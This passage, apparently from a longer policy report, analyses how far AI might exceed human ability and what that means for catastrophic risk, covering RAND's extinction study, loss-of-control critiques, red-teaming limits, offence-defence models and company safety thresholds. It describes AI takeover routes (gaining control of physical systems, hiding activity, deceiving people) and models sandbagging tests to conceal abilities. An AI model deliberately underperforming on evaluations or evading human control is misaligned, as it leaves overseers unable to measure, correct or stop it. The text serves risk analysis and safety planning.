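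History fits both views, since most people who try to seize a country fail and a few succeed. A modest edge is dangerous mainly if it lasts, so a threat model of this kind needs an estimate of how quickly opponents adapt. Persuasion research provides little evidence about that, because it usually studies a single conversation with a stranger.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer's 2025 study at RAND examined whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one.

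The team considered three routes to human extinction. It thought nuclear war would probably not be enough, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely dispersed. It could not rule out the other two routes. It judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale might not. The team thought that each route would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident.

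The team concluded that an AI system would need all four abilities it identified, and none of them clearly requires superhuman intelligence. Having the objective takes no skill. People already gain control of physical systems, recruit helpers and hide what they are doing, though never on this scale. Operating without people depends at least as much on robots and factories as on intelligence. Low headroom would make the project less likely to succeed, but it would not put any of the four abilities out of an AI system's reach.

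Critics objected that the RAND study ignored loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, and the critics gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The critics also saw no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to the three routes RAND studied.

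The criticism is right that loss of control requires much less destruction than extinction does. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb more cities. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing in the following year and kept fighting. Surrender depends less on how many people an attacker kills than on whether the survivors think resistance is hopeless. An AI system would have to convince them of that, which would be easier if it were visibly far stronger than they were.

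The study is still useful for the narrower question it set out to answer. But given its scope, "very hard to cause extinction" does not mean "very hard to cause a permanent catastrophe".

### What large headroom would change

If people were already close to the limit in every dangerous field, experts could eventually understand anything an AI system did, and their tests would reveal most of what it could do. A threat model can't safely rest on either assumption if headroom is large.

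Companies often have red teams attack their systems to find weaknesses. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail, the company can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 300 tries above. But this applies only to attackers like the red team. Hiring more of them, however many, would not show how often a much better attacker would succeed.

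There is already some evidence that large groups of people miss weaknesses that machines can find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding gaps in certain safeguards as the hundreds of participants in its public reward programme combined. A company that relied on those participants alone would have overestimated its protection, although in this case the defender had the better tool.

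As with the biology tests, scores based on experts' answers don't show whether a model is slightly better than the experts or vastly better. Tests with no maximum score can avoid this problem, such as those in which models compete against each other or try to solve problems that nobody has solved. The results still have to be checkable. People took much longer to check the attack on the weakened version of AES than the model took to find it, so checking can be the slowest step even when people can follow the work.

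A capable model might also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, calls deliberate underperformance in tests "sandbagging". When OpenAI cannot get a model to show its true ability, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers whether that model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists that possibility as a limitation of its analysis.

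Large headroom would also make defences built for known routes less reliable. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI tracks an area of ability most closely only if it can identify a plausible route from that ability to severe harm. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since nobody can test for every conceivable danger. But if AI could far surpass people in some field, the most important route might be one that people had not foreseen.

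Some defences don't depend on predicting the method of attack. A backup helps a company recover from an intrusion, whichever flaw the intruder used. Limiting what an AI system can reach restricts the damage it can do by any method that relies on that access. These defences still rest on assumptions, and a sufficiently capable system might find a way around the limits, but they leave the defender with fewer things to predict.

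### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use better AI too, so greater ability on both sides may help either one. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to study how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more. In both models, more investment favoured attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high.

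A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *q*. Defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, which leaves attackers with an average of 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws left for attackers | Chance that attackers have at least one |
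|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Large headroom can help defenders, because improvement favours attackers only until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it favours defenders. If no possible searcher could find more than half, both sides would remain at the point that is best for attackers. Defenders could eventually find nearly all of them if searchers could become almost perfect.

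The last column is less encouraging, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Attackers would often end up with no flaw to exploit only if searchers on both sides missed fewer than one in 100. Slow repairs would make matters worse. The example also assumes that the two sides improve together, but attackers who got the better tool a year earlier could use it before defenders had it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes the hopeful argument that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. It does not estimate how much each side would gain. Getting access first could help defenders, but small organisations with old software may be unable to take advantage of it.

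The result is less likely to carry over to persuasion or biology. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a repaired flaw stays repaired unless somebody reintroduces it. Nobody can list and remove all the ways a person might be misled. In biology, defenders can improve detection and protective equipment, but they have to protect everybody, while an attacker chooses when and where to act.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

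The three companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability or use that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four, and OpenAI has two levels in each of three areas. Its High level covers abilities that increase existing dangers, and its Critical level covers abilities that could create unprecedented ones. Most of these thresholds concern uplift, expert-level ability or quantity, rather than ability beyond any person's.

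| Threshold | What a model would have to do | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing types of chemical and biological weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical background | Uplift |
| Anthropic, new types of chemical and biological weapon | Replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists | Expert ability |
| Anthropic, AI with harmful goals in important roles | Act alone and deceive people with moderate skill, while having wide access | Moderate ability combined with access |
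| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Expert ability in quantity, or the resulting pace |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help novices to create known threats | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people | Help that takes experts further, or full automation |
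| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Quantity |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Break into many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack | High ability without human help, with no stated human baseline |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Expert ability in quantity |
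| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Ability beyond people, or the resulting pace |

The "superhuman research scientist" is the only entry that explicitly requires a model to surpass people. A very large number of AI researchers of ordinary ability might speed up progress enough to reach the thresholds based on pace. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two normally would. If models usually improved ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the pace would mean they improved 81-fold (9²), not 18-fold.

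Google sets critical levels for AI ability in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The 2025 version of its framework defined the weapons and cyberattack levels by uplift. It defined the highest level for AI research as the ability to automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, which is again expert ability in quantity. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for some areas so that it could respond to significant risks before a model reached a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the change but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

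The companies disagree most about persuasion. Google counts harmful manipulation among its severe risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle persuasion separately, through rules on how its models behave and how political campaigns may use them. Anthropic's thresholds cover neither persuasion nor cyberattacks. The finding that AI outperforms expert persuaders in text conversations therefore triggers no threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic.

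Low thresholds make sense if human-level skill is enough to cause a catastrophe, because they trigger safeguards before anyone has established how much headroom there is. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI with harmful goals can apply to a system with only moderate skill if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems.

The frameworks don't distinguish between models that have passed the highest threshold, so they treat a model slightly better than the best hackers the same as one vastly better, although the second might need entirely different safeguards. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI is allowed to exceed people, which could fill this gap if somebody found a suitable way to measure the difference.

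It is also getting harder to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out an earlier threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. On 10 November, the company disclosed that it had met its current research threshold. According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers expected as well as observed progress.

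### Planning when the headroom is unknown

The case for a precaution depends on its cost and on how much it would help if headroom turned out to be large. Suppose that it costs *C*, and that if headroom is large it prevents a share *e* of a loss *L*. If the chance of large headroom is *p*, the precaution is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a fifth of a $500 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of large headroom is above 1%. If the same precaution cost $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. Uncertainty about headroom is therefore a good reason to take cheap precautions, but not every expensive one.

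The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough *L* can justify almost anything, even when the evidence for *p* and *e* is very weak. It also leaves out the harm that a precaution may do. A rule that keeps strong AI from attackers may also keep it from defenders, and money spent on exotic dangers cannot be spent on patching hospital computers. Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

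OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models while the company strengthened its security. In August its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. These precautions are a substantial burden for a company in a race, but the burden is small compared with the harm from a major attack on critical systems.

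The mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. A company that assumes too much headroom can loosen its restrictions when the evidence improves, although it will not get back the lost time. One that assumes too little can correct its mistake if the first sign of trouble is a minor incident, but not if it is a permanent loss of control. Planners should therefore lean towards assuming more headroom where failure would be irreversible, and can learn from experience where it would not.

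A developer can treat a model as dangerous when it cannot rule out the danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It introduced stricter controls and paused internal work that did not yet meet them. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports. Waiting for a firm conclusion would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

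Another approach is to leave a margin between the level that triggers a response and the level that is dangerous. Google sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The margin needed depends on how fast models improve. If a company tests every three months, an ability that doubles every six months can grow by about 41% between tests, and one that doubles every two months can grow by about 183%. A margin that was safe last year may be too small now, so Google allows for testing more often or lowering the alert threshold.

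Some precautions are worth taking however large the headroom is. Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would also help against human attackers and accidents, so their value doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. Faster software repair helps against both novices and superhuman hackers, though it may not be enough against superhuman ones.

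Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". If headroom is small, experts have a fair chance of noticing a problem. If it is large, a dangerous model may look fine to everyone who checks it, so developers would need to decide in advance what evidence of safety they require to go ahead.
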